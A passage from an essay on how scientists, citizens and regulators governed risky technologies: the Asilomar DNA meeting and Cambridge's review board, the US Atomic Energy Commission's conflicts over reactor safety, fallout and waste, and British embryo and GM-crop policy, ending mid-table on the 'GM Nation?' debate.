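David Baltimore, another organiser, opened the meeting by ruling out biological weapons as a subject, even though he thought recombinant DNA might be the most potent technology for making them. One of the meeting's working groups wanted the final statement to call for a treaty against altering microbes for military purposes, but the organisers left this out. Baltimore explained that the participants were split over whether it was a practical matter or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. Berg instead offered a vaguer sentence, that some experiments should not go ahead with the containment then available. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that the Soviet Union had by then secretly begun using recombinant DNA to develop weapons, and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved.

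The participants did not discuss money either. A few weeks earlier, Berg had been horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco were secretly seeking a patent on a key technique. Cobb thinks that if this had become public, the scientists' effort to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer, who attended, complained the same year that the meeting had not explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications, including the possibility of engineering human beings (Inf'OGM, 2025).

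The participants agreed that the measures to keep the bacteria from escaping should match each experiment's estimated risk. Containment would be partly physical, such as special laboratories, and partly biological, using bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside. They disagreed sharply over which experiments needed which level of containment, since nobody could measure the risks without doing some of the experiments.

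On the third evening at Asilomar, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence suits and workers' compensation, and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with final authority over their research. Fredrickson writes that this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The next day they approved the organisers' statement with only four or five votes against, one from a scientist who protested that he had not seen the final wording. The threat that outsiders would decide for them helped to produce this self-regulation.

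A new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement the following day as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The full NIH guidelines followed in June 1976. They graded laboratories from P1 to P4, the most secure. They also graded the weakened bacteria, with "EK2" meaning a strain that would rarely survive outside the laboratory. The NIH was setting safety rules for research it funded. Park and Thacher (1977) objected in *Dealing With Experts*, an article in Science for the People's magazine, that most of the panel that wrote the guidelines used the technique or planned to. The guidelines also did not cover industry, as *One city's concern* (The Press, 1977) pointed out.

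### Cambridge calls its own witnesses

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its biologists objected, a local newspaper took up the story, and the city council held two crowded hearings in June and July 1976. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who loathed Harvard, told its delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room did not understand scientists' abbreviations. He also warned that a "Frankenstein" might crawl out of the laboratory. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* records that the council voted 5–4 at the second hearing for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. The council also decided to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

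The city manager, James Sullivan, had to choose the board's members. In his letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained why he had rejected two designs. On a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two sides would have competed to win over the neutral members. For a board of scientists, it would have been hard to find any without a settled view, and some residents were already uneasy about the experiments being controlled by scientists with an interest in them. Sullivan therefore picked nine residents from different backgrounds, including a nurse, a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor specialising in infectious diseases and a businessman who had once been mayor. The commissioner of health, who was to chair the board, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, which left eight voting members.

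These were laypeople in that none of them did this research, but they were not representative of the city, and they were neither elected nor chosen by lottery. They could advise the council, hire consultants, and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for reports and laboratory plans, but only the council could make law.

Sullivan gave the board two months. It took more than four, hearing 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberating for 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. Witnesses included NIH officials, eminent supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and members of Science for the People. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended allowing P3 research under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. Vellucci proposed a total ban, but the proposal failed. On 7 February the council passed an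 ordinance based on the board's report by nine votes to none. Vellucci voted for it but filed an affidavit recording his opposition.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) kept the scientists' scale and tightened it in several places:

| | NIH guidelines, 1976 | Cambridge ordinance, 1977 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Scientists with federal support | Anyone doing recombinant DNA experiments in the city |
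| P3 experiments | EK2 bacteria for some | EK2 bacteria for all |
| Experiments needing more than P3 and EK2 | Some allowed, under stricter containment | None allowed |
| Each institution's safety committee | Required | Must also include a technician and an outside resident whom the city approves |
| Outside oversight | The NIH | A city committee that can inspect laboratories |

Institutions also had to train all laboratory staff in safety, try to detect whether the bacteria were living in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city. The city could fine a violator $200 a day, a small sum for Harvard, but it could also close the laboratory.

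Several of these additions concern people who were not represented at Asilomar. The board that demanded technicians on safety committees had taken evidence from technicians, which suggests that their evidence mattered, although molecular biologists could have thought of the idea themselves. The technical conditions were less original. Daniel Hayes, the former mayor who took over as chairman, said that the extra rules came from other groups' reports and that the EK2 requirement began with a University of Michigan study. He wanted it because the NIH might later move some P4 experiments down to P3 laboratories. Dalton reported at the time, in *DNA, Eventually*, that Meselson thought the requirement stricter than necessary but otherwise approved of the report, and that George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed the research, also approved of it.

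The Cambridge board, like a panel of a plant's neighbours, had reason to be too cautious, but it still let the research proceed. Bogiatzis-Gibbons sees a danger that citizens' panels will depend on one side's experts. The board avoided this because Harvard's scientists were publicly contradicting one another and it could compare their answers, an advantage few towns have. Park and Thacher, who admired the board, warned that its success depended on how the city's officials happened to choose its members.

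The ordinance could not bind anyone outside Cambridge. According to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Councillor Barbara Ackerman, who had steered the proposals through, argued that a ban would only send scientists to "their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town. Patients who might one day need drugs made with recombinant DNA, most of whom lived far from both towns, also had no vote.

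### Self-government or control of the question

Admirers of Asilomar believe that scientists noticed a danger first and stopped work until they had rules. Roy Curtiss, a biologist who was there, told Michigan Public (2025) that the scientists were in effect judging their own work. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan thinks this was appropriate at the time because so few people did this research. The strongest evidence for the admirers' view is the pause itself, which delayed the careers of the scientists who called for it.

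Critics reply that the scientists kept control by defining the question. In 2015, the science and law scholar Sheila Jasanoff, J. Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued that by treating the problem as one of technical risk, the scientists had also settled who was competent to discuss it. Hurlbut's later essay, *Taking responsibility* (2025), identifies Asilomar's legacy as this model of self-regulation rather than any particular rule. It argues that such a model may protect scientists' autonomy for a while but has eventually bred distrust. Events in Cambridge give this some support, since Sullivan's letter cited the worry about self-interested scientists only eighteen months after Asilomar.

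The critics are right that the agenda was narrow. Berg seems to have preferred it that way from the start. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, students wanted to argue about the ethics of engineering people, while he would rather have talked about health hazards. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how public debate in America moved the same way in the years after Asilomar, from the ethics of altering human beings to accidents and regulation.

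However, including laypeople in Cambridge did not broaden the question. Sullivan, who answered to an elected council, told the board to consider only whether P3 research might harm public health. The members kept to this, although they complained in their report that the controversy raised philosophical issues beyond their remit and that the "inner circles of the scientific establishment" should not settle such risks alone. Who sits on a body and what it may discuss are separate decisions, and someone who wants a debate about ethics or patents has to win both. There was also a practical case for a narrow question, since the scientists at Asilomar agreed on containment in four days but could hardly have agreed on the morality of engineering human beings in that time.

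The failure to tell participants about the patent is harder to excuse. They could have limited their discussion to safety and still been told that two universities stood to profit from what they decided. Anyone judging their conduct needed to know that.

### A clean record

Fifteen years after Asilomar, Fredrickson reported that none of the hazards the scientists debated had appeared. He thought it unfair to judge the meeting by this outcome, because nobody in 1975 could have known it. The absence of harm could mean that containment worked or that the risks were small to begin with.

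A conference in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into a dangerous germ, and the NIH began relaxing its guidelines substantially at the end of 1978. If each experiment under the looser rules had carried a 3 in 100,000 chance of causing an outbreak, laboratories would have had only about a 5% chance of completing 100,000 experiments without one. A long record without outbreaks under loose rules is therefore good evidence that ordinary experiments were safe without the strictest precautions. It is much weaker evidence about the few most dangerous experiments, which scientists did rarely or not at all.

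So the risk was probably small, and the early rules were stricter than they needed to be. The pause may still have been a good decision, because nobody could then rule out an epidemic, the pause delayed research by only a few months, and the rules were relaxed as knowledge improved. The record also covers only accidents, and nothing agreed at Asilomar stopped the Soviet weapons programme.

### The fiftieth anniversary

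In February 2025 about 300 people attended a new meeting at Asilomar. The organisers tried to correct the first meeting's guest list by bringing in more women, social scientists and young researchers, along with campaigners, members of Indigenous populations, and participants from China and the Global South, both of which had been absent in 1975. It was still not easy to attend. Kosmehl (2025), of the campaign group Save Our Seeds, went on a grant, and a participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter, which promotes biotechnology, was "among the few Africans" there.

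The meeting included so many interests that it could not agree on a common statement. Instead, it published 27 "entreaties". Each needed the support of about a tenth of the participants, and none is binding. Cobb, who took part, reports that the meeting held no debate on engineering human embryos or on gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, even though critics of gene drives attended.

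The most detailed entreaty concerned the use of AI in biotechnology and proposed ways to assess its risks and prevent misuse. Cobb's own comparison is less hopeful. He argues that society must debate a technology before it becomes a business, and that it is already too late to do much about AI because large financial interests are involved. The scientists who paused in 1974 did have less money at stake than the AI company staff who now call for slower development. But Cobb's rule is too pessimistic if it means that commerce ends public control. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that when companies wanted to manufacture with recombinant DNA in Cambridge in November 1980, the council called its citizens' board back to study the question.

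## Nuclear technology: a regulator that was also a promoter

The NIH paid for much of the DNA research it regulated. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) combined such roles on a far larger scale. From 1954 until its abolition in 1975, it made nuclear weapons, promoted nuclear power and decided whether reactors were safe enough to run.

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946 to take over the wartime bomb programme. In 1954 it told the AEC to encourage private companies to build reactors as well, and in the same law made it responsible for protecting the public from radiation. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), politicians mainly feared that the Soviet Union would develop nuclear power first, and they wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. The country did not urgently need the electricity. Power companies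 were wary of the cost and the danger, so the AEC offered them free research, subsidies and the loan of fuel. One of its five commissioners, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

### The committee that watched the AEC

Formally, few agencies have been more accountable than the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A Joint Committee of nine senators and nine representatives handled every bill on atomic energy, and the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". By the early 1960s the committee also authorised the AEC's whole budget. Walker (1992) points out in *Containing the Atom* that if the committee opposed the AEC, the agency had no other committee to turn to. The Joint Committee could demand information, ask questions and punish, which is everything Bovens requires of a forum. But its leading members wanted more reactors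 built sooner. Because they complained far more often about slow licensing than about lax safety, the AEC learned to avoid delays in licensing.

An early case shows how the AEC's dual role affected safety. In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build an experimental reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reported that they could not be sure it would be safe there. The AEC offered the report to the Joint Committee only in confidence, refused to give it to the governor of Michigan, and approved construction by three votes to one. The AEC's chairman had already told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking. In the AEC's defense, the companies had promised more tests before starting the reactor. Some of the fuel melted in 1966, three years after the reactor first ran, but hardly any radioactivity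 escaped.

The Joint Committee was furious that it had not been informed, and in 1957 it got Congress to require public hearings and publication of the advisers' reports. It attached these reforms to the Price-Anderson Act, which the industry badly wanted. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. The Act added $500 million of government cover and limited total liability to the combined $560 million. That year the AEC estimated that the worst accident might kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage, more than twelve times the limit. The Act guaranteed victims some money, but it also removed much of the pressure that liability would have put on reactor owners.

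### Emergency cooling

A reactor's fuel stays dangerously hot after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material in it keeps decaying. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core within a minute or so, or the fuel may melt. By 1966 the US Atomic Energy Commission knew that a molten core in one of the new, larger reactors might break through the containment building. Safety therefore depended on emergency cooling, which engineers had designed largely from computer calculations.

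In late 1970 contractors in Idaho tested those calculations on a model core nine inches long. They heated it, let the water out through a break and injected the emergency supply. Steam pressure blocked the flow, and about 90% of the new water ran out through the same break without reaching the core. The test showed that the calculations could be badly wrong. It did not prove that a real system would fail, because the model differed from a commercial reactor in important ways. For instance, it had one cooling loop, while real plants had two to four.

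The AEC kept the result from the public and at first even from the Joint Committee. Two of the committee's members heard about the problem while visiting Idaho. Within weeks of the *Washington Post* printing the story in May 1971, the AEC issued interim safety criteria, before its task force had finished studying the question. The criteria allowed the metal tubes around the fuel to reach 2,300°F in an accident. Researchers at Oak Ridge, one of the AEC's laboratories, had found that the tubes could become brittle after 35 minutes at 1,950°F.

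The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at MIT, took up the issue. Its main investigators were Henry Kendall, a physicist, and Daniel Ford, an economics graduate in his twenties. They knew little about reactor engineering, but when they visited Oak Ridge they found that the experts there shared their doubts. Local hearings on individual reactors began to stall over the question, so the AEC moved the dispute to one national hearing, which opened in January 1972.

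According to Ford and Kendall (1974), AEC employees sat as the hearing board. Reactor makers, power companies and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups took part. The coalition could question witnesses but could not compel anyone to appear. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards did not take part, and in *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing* (1972), a letter to the AEC's chairman, it insisted that the public should receive its advice only in written reports on which its members agreed. This rule hid the disagreements that the citizens' groups wanted to ask about.

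The groups found them anyway, after threatening to sue under the Freedom of Information Act. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, an account sympathetic to the critics, quotes much of what came out. Shortly before the AEC adopted the criteria, two of its own specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned that nobody understood the cooling systems well enough to license reactors on that basis. When the groups' lawyer asked whether any member of the task force could not support its testimony, one raised his hand, and the chairman admitted that this man understood the disputed point better than he did. An Oak Ridge scientist read out the names of 28 colleagues with similar reservations. The AEC official in charge of reactor research accepted that his office censored reports but said it removed only speculation.

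Dissenters suffered professionally. The AEC moved Rosen to an advisory post as the hearing began, and the manager of the Idaho safety programme lost his job after testifying about the censorship. Their employers denied any reprisal. Scientists in Cambridge had contradicted each other in public without being asked, but disagreement among nuclear safety experts came out only through cross-examination, a legal threat and documents posted in unmarked envelopes.

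At the end of 1973 the AEC lowered the limit to 2,200°F, but it never accepted that the existing plants were unsafe. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) records that in 1975 a federal court upheld the AEC's refusal to close twenty of them or cut their power. Walker thinks the technical problems were real but solvable, and that the AEC did itself more damage by trying to reassure people before it had the answers. This seems fair. The hearing produced a stricter rule and showed outsiders how much the AEC's confidence depended on silencing experts, though it did not uncover an imminent disaster.

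It also left a more likely danger largely unexamined. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania began with a valve that stuck open rather than a burst pipe. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread their instruments and turned it down. About half the core melted. Little radioactivity escaped, and most later studies found no clear health effects among people nearby.

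### Splitting the agency

After the Detroit dispute, the Joint Committee's staff had considered separating promotion from regulation but decided against it, mainly because there were too few qualified people for two agencies. By the early 1970s almost everyone favoured a split. The NRC's *History* notes that this included both supporters of nuclear power, who wanted regulation that the public would trust, and critics, who hoped for stricter regulation. Chet Holifield, the Joint Committee's most energetic promoter of nuclear power, introduced the bill himself, and the House passed the final version by 372 votes to 1.

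President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began work on 19 January 1975, alongside a separate agency for energy research and development that later became part of the Department of Energy (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025). Congress abolished the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy two years later.

The Three Mile Island accident happened under the new regulator, so separating regulation from promotion did not guarantee safety. Better evidence for separating them comes from Japan, which until 2012 kept its nuclear regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded that the regulator and the power company had both known before 2011 that a large tsunami could cut off power at the Fukushima plant, and that the regulator had let the company delay acting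 on the risk. The commission called this regulatory capture. One country's experience cannot settle whether the two roles should be separated, but it is hard to see what Japan gained from combining them that could have been worth the risk.

### People under the fallout

Regulating reactors was only one of the AEC's conflicts. It also tested nuclear weapons and told people living nearby whether the tests were safe.

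On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, and radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands to the east. The Navy took about two days to evacuate the 82 people on Rongelap and a neighbouring atoll, and longer to reach 157 others on Utirik. Those on Rongelap received between 1.5 and 2 gray of radiation to the whole body. Without treatment, a dose of about 4 gray kills half of the people exposed to it. Their thyroid glands absorbed several times more than the rest of their bodies, from radioactive iodine. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) announced that the islanders had no burns and were well, but within weeks many had burns and were losing their hair.

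The United States governed the Marshall Islands on behalf of the United Nations (UN), so the Marshallese petitioned the UN to stop the nuclear tests there. The tests continued until 1958. The US National Cancer Institute has since estimated that fallout will cause about 170 cancers among the roughly 25,000 people who lived in the islands during those years. That is under 2% of all cancers in this population, but the estimated share is about 55% among the 82 people from Rongelap and a neighbouring atoll.

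Compensation came slowly. Congress paid the Rongelap victims about $11,000 each in the 1960s. A 1986 agreement set up a $150 million fund and barred the islanders from suing in American courts. A tribunal created under that agreement later awarded more than $2 billion, mostly for ruined land, but the fund ran out after paying less than 1% of the land awards.

The AEC exploded about a hundred bombs above ground in Nevada between 1951 and 1962. It preferred to test when the wind was blowing away from Las Vegas and Los Angeles, so the fallout often drifted over small towns in Nevada and Utah. Much of it travelled further, and children across the country drank milk containing radioactive iodine. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that the iodine would cause between 11,000 and 212,000 extra thyroid cancers. The Joint Committee held open hearings on fallout in 1957, and Holifield (1957),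 in *The Nature of Radioactive Fallout and Its Effects on Man*, called fallout a matter of serious public concern. Walker and Wellock credit the wider controversy with lowering the official exposure limits, but testing in Nevada resumed in 1961 after a pause.

The courts gave the victims little help. A federal judge found the government negligent towards ten of them in 1984, but an appeals court overturned the ruling because the law protects officials' policy choices from such claims. Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990. It paid $50,000 to people who had lived in certain counties and developed certain cancers, without making them prove that radiation was the cause. By the time the act expired in June 2024, it had paid about $2.6 billion to some 41,000 people, including uranium miners and test-site workers.

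Congress revived the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in July 2025. Downwind residents can now claim $100,000, and the areas covered include all of Utah, Idaho and New Mexico. New Mexicans exposed by the first nuclear test, in 1945, had waited almost eighty years to become eligible. Claims close at the end of 2027, and the law still leaves out the Marshall Islanders. The payments came far too late to influence the officials who decided when and where to test.

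### Three places to bury waste

Used reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most experts favour burying it deep underground. Countries have chosen burial sites in very different ways:

| | Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Onkalo, Finland | Forsmark, Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of site | Congress, 1987 | Waste company; parliament agreed in 2001 | Waste company, 2009; government agreed in 2022 |
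| Local say | Nevada objected; Congress overrode it in 2002 | Municipality could refuse; voted 20–7 in favour | Municipality could refuse; voted 38–7 in favour |
| Cost | About $15 billion spent, of an estimated $96 billion | About €1 billion to build, €5 billion over its lifetime | About $1.1 billion to build |
| Position | No licence; funding ended around 2011 | Built; awaiting an operating licence at the end of 2025 | Construction began in 2025; opening expected in the late 2030s |

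The costs are not directly comparable, because the American estimate covers more than a century of work and nearly twenty times as much waste as Finland's. Still, the United States has made far less progress. American law required the government to start collecting spent fuel in 1998. It has collected almost none, and has paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages for the delay.

Congress had planned to compare three sites, in Texas, Washington state and Nevada, but in 1987 it passed a law dropping the first two. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington, while Nevada had only two representatives. Nevadans called the law the "Screw Nevada Bill", and their politicians fought it for decades until the Obama administration gave up on the site.

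In the 1990s, two municipalities in northern Sweden voted to reject the waste company, and it withdrew. It then concentrated on places that already had nuclear plants, and two of them competed for the project. The industry promised them money for local development, with three-quarters going to the loser. The ability to refuse probably made people more willing to listen, since agreeing to a study did not commit them to anything.

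Besides their veto, the Finnish and Swedish hosts had lived with reactors for decades, and many of their residents worked in them. Nevada has no nuclear power plants and had already endured the bomb tests. Nye County, where Yucca Mountain stands, has supported the project, and most of the opposition came from the rest of the state. If the United States had followed the Nordic rule and asked only the local community, Yucca Mountain might have opened over the objections of people in Las Vegas, about 90 miles away.

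### Too safe to be cheap?

Many supporters of nuclear power think the United States learned the wrong lesson from the AEC. They argue that a separate regulator, judged only on accidents, keeps adding requirements. The resulting harm is real, but it doesn't lead to hearings as an accident would. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in 2007 that coal power in Europe killed about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power killed fewer than 0.1.

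A large reactor produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. If it replaces coal at those rates, it saves about 200 lives a year, so a safety review that delays it by a year has to prevent at least 200 expected deaths to be worthwhile on health grounds alone. Removing a 1% chance of an accident that would kill 20,000 people would just meet that threshold. If the reactor replaces gas, which is much cleaner than coal, the delay leads to only about 20 deaths. Both figures exclude the delay's effect on the climate.

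Direct evidence of this harm comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority, which shut two large nuclear plants in 1985, after inspections became stricter following the Three Mile Island accident, and burned more coal instead. Severnini (2017) found that babies born in the most affected places were about 134 grams lighter on average. Local opposition can be expensive too. New York's Shoreham plant cost about $6 billion and never sold any power, because the county and the state refused to take part in an evacuation plan.

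It is harder to say how much of the cost of nuclear power comes from regulation. Jessika Trancik and colleagues at MIT (2020) found that more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Some of those expenses resulted from new safety rules, but many resulted from poor planning and falling productivity. Costs also rose in France, where objectors had much less power to delay construction. They fell in South Korea, which repeatedly built similar reactors, although investigators there discovered in 2012 and 2013 that suppliers had forged safety certificates for thousands of parts.

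The NRC's recent record also counts against the strongest version of the complaint. EIRP (2026), an energy-policy group in Washington, recounts that Congress raised the agency's budget by two-thirds in the 2000s to handle an expected rush of applications, but the boom never arrived. The NRC then licensed fourteen large reactors, and companies have finished only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, for about $35 billion, more than double the original estimate. Cheap gas and bad construction management stopped more of these projects than the regulator did.

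Regulation probably made American reactors considerably more expensive, without being the main reason so few were built. Hearings also did not necessarily cause delay. The one on emergency cooling lasted well over a year, and existing plants kept running under the interim criteria during that time.

### The 2025 order

Congress tried a moderate remedy in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. President Trump went much further in Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025. He blamed the NRC for the shortage of new reactors and set a goal of quadrupling the country's nuclear capacity by 2050. The order requires the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite nearly all its rules by November 2026. The NRC must also reconsider the assumption that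 even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk, and cut the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law allows.

The NRC remains legally separate from the Department of Energy, and its commissioners still vote on licences. But the White House now directs the rewriting of the NRC's rules and reviews them before they take effect, which it did not previously do for independent commissions. In June 2025 Trump also dismissed a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a reason, although the law lets a president remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

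Defenders can say this makes the NRC more accountable, since it now answers more directly to an elected official. But the AEC also answered to elected politicians, and its trouble was that they mostly wanted reactors built quickly. In the EIRP report *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues call for targeted reforms. Deadlines and a duty to count the benefits of nuclear power would fit that description, and they address the complaint about excessive caution. Weakening the outside advisers and making commissioners easier to dismiss would not fit it, because these changes make it harder for anyone inside the agency to say that a reactor is not ready.

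## Embryo research and genetically modified crops in Britain

Britain has allowed research on human embryos since 1990, under a permanent authority with a lay majority, and in 2015 it became the first country to legalise a treatment that gives a child some of a third person's DNA. Nobody there grows genetically modified (GM) crops commercially, although the government held a national debate about them in 2003 and then approved one in principle. Comparing the two cases helps rule out explanations that apply equally to both, such as national character, but the technologies differ in so many ways that the comparison cannot isolate a single cause.

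### The Warnock committee

Louise Brown, born in Oldham in 1978, was the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock* recounts that in 1982 the government asked a committee to examine the ethics of the new techniques. Its chair, Mary Warnock, was a philosopher and former headmistress. The other fifteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. Only one member, Anne McLaren, did research on embryos, and she worked with mouse embryos. The committee's main subject was ethics, which the scientists at Asilomar had kept off their agenda.

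The members could not agree on when a person begins to exist, so their 1984 report instead considered how people ought to treat an embryo. It concluded that the law should give embryos some protection, though less than a child's, and that scientists should be able to study them under licence for up to 14 days after fertilisation. At about day 15 a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form. Until about then an embryo can split into twins, so it is hard to call it one individual, and it has no nervous system with which to feel pain.

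Embryos develop gradually, so any limit is somewhat arbitrary. Warnock defended a limit set in days because everyone can count to fourteen and an inspector can check it. The compromise did not satisfy three committee members who opposed all research on embryos, or four more who opposed creating embryos for research.

In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a bill that would have ended embryo research, but it ran out of time. Scientists and patients then began to campaign for the research. In April 1990, a few days before the decisive vote, doctors in London announced the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested for inherited disease. The Commons voted by 364 to 193 to let research continue. Horsey, in *Warnock Report (1984)*, credits the Warnock report with making permissive regulation possible.

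The 14-day limit had little effect on scientists' work for a quarter of a century, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for 14 days. Two teams came close in 2016, reaching 12 or 13 days. The rule now prevents experiments that scientists could do, and some of them want Parliament to extend the limit to 28 days.

### An authority that doctors cannot run

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* made it a crime to create or keep an embryo outside the body without a licence. It also set up the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license and inspect clinics and laboratories. The health secretary appoints every member. Neither the chair nor the deputy may be a doctor, an embryo researcher or someone who funds such research. At least a third of the other members, but fewer than half, must come from those groups. An authority of twelve, for example,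 must have exactly four members from those groups and eight lay people.

This gives the authority enough expertise to question a clinic while preventing the professions from outvoting everyone else. The HFEA's information pack for applicants says that nobody who counts as a professional can apply for a lay post. "Lay" here only means from outside the field. Ministers choose the lay members, who need not resemble the population, and the Act reserves no seats for patients.

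Researchers and clinics answer to the HFEA, which can refuse or withdraw a licence. The HFEA answers to ministers, Parliament and the courts. Its *Standing orders* (2026) set out how the HFEA delegates licensing to a committee and a smaller panel. A committee of MPs reviewed these arrangements in 2005. Its chair wrote in Progress Educational Trust's *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws* that the foundations were still sound, but the Act and the HFEA were struggling to keep up with technology and social attitudes.

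### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that supply its energy. They carry 37 genes, which children inherit only from their mothers, and faults in those genes can disable or kill a child. In the technique that Newcastle doctors developed, an embryologist fertilises the mother's egg and a donor's egg with the father's sperm. The embryologist then removes the nuclear DNA from both eggs and puts the parents' nuclear DNA into the donor's egg. The child gets well over 99% of its DNA from its parents and has the donor's healthy mitochondria. A daughter would pass those mitochondria to her own children, so some of the people who bear the risks will not be born for decades.

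Parliament had banned treatment with genetically altered embryos, but in 2008 it allowed ministers to propose an exception for mitochondrial disease. An expert panel convened by the HFEA reviewed the science in 2011, 2013 and 2014. Each time it found no evidence that the technique was unsafe but asked for further experiments. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, concluded in 2012 that treatment would be ethical if it proved safe and effective.

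The HFEA consulted the public in the second half of 2012. It recruited about 30 people in each of three cities for workshops that met twice, surveyed a representative sample of nearly 1,000 people, held open meetings, talked to patients and put a questionnaire online. The people it recruited were broadly favourable, while the 1,800 or so who chose to answer the questionnaire were much more divided. The authority told ministers in 2013 that there was general support. When the Department of Health invited comments on draft regulations the next year, well over half of about 1,850 responses opposed the draft.

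Ministers went ahead, and MPs had a free vote, in which parties do not tell them how to vote. On 3 February 2015 the Commons approved the regulations by 382 to 128. Three weeks later the Lords voted 280 to 48 against delaying them and then approved them. Treatment still could not begin, because the HFEA waited for a fourth scientific review before licensing the Newcastle clinic in 2017. It also required separate approval for each patient.

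In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that seven of the 22 women it had treated had given birth to eight babies, all of whom were developing normally. Doctors found some of the mother's faulty mitochondrial DNA in three of the babies, at levels of up to 16%, far below the level that usually causes disease. Eight children are too few to rule out uncommon harms, and the oldest were still toddlers.

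Fourteen years passed between the first review and the published births. Some women who might have used the treatment in 2011 will have been too old by the time the clinic got its licence. A New York doctor moved faster, using a similar technique for a couple he treated in Mexico. Their baby was born in 2016, but other families could learn very little about the risks from a single case with limited follow-up.

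### GM food before the debate

At first, British shoppers made little fuss about GM food. In 1996 two supermarkets began selling purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and it sold well. Most vegetarian cheese already contained an enzyme from modified microbes. Then the American company Monsanto sent Europe unlabelled soya that mixed GM and ordinary beans, so shoppers could no longer choose whether to buy GM food.

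The timing was terrible. For years ministers had told the public that beef was safe despite an epidemic of bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", in cattle. In March 1996 they admitted that the disease had probably begun to kill people. By 1999 scientists were arguing publicly about whether GM potatoes harmed rats, shops had withdrawn the tomato purée, and campaigners were destroying trial crops.

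The government had started those trials in 1998 to find out how GM crops would affect farmland wildlife. In 2001 an advisory body, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, said ministers should also hold a public debate before deciding whether to let farmers grow the crops. The government agreed, but at first it offered £250,000, which advisers called "derisory", according to Hagan's *Public debate or PR stunt?*. The organisers eventually got the budget doubled. Michael Meacher, the environment minister until 2003, later told the Open University that the government had kept the debate small because it did not want many people to take part.

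### "GM Nation?"

The debate, called "GM Nation?", ran for six weeks from 3 June 2003. *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the debate's official evaluators, reports six large national meetings with about 1,000 participants, around 40 regional meetings and, on the contractors' estimate, more than 600 local ones. About 20,000 people attended, and the organisers received 36,553 questionnaires. The organisers had also run nine workshops the previous autumn, eight of them with people who had no prior involvement, so that ordinary citizens could influence which questions the debate covered.

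Anyone could attend the meetings or fill in a form, so the organisers expected committed people to dominate. They recruited 77 others, from a broad range of backgrounds, into ten groups. Each group met twice, and in the two weeks between meetings its members read about GM crops and kept diaries of what they found. After the debate, the evaluators commissioned a survey, which Ipsos' *GM Food* summarises.

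| | How people came to take part | Number | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Anyone could complete it | 36,553 forms | 54% never wanted GM crops grown in Britain; 8% were happy to eat GM food |
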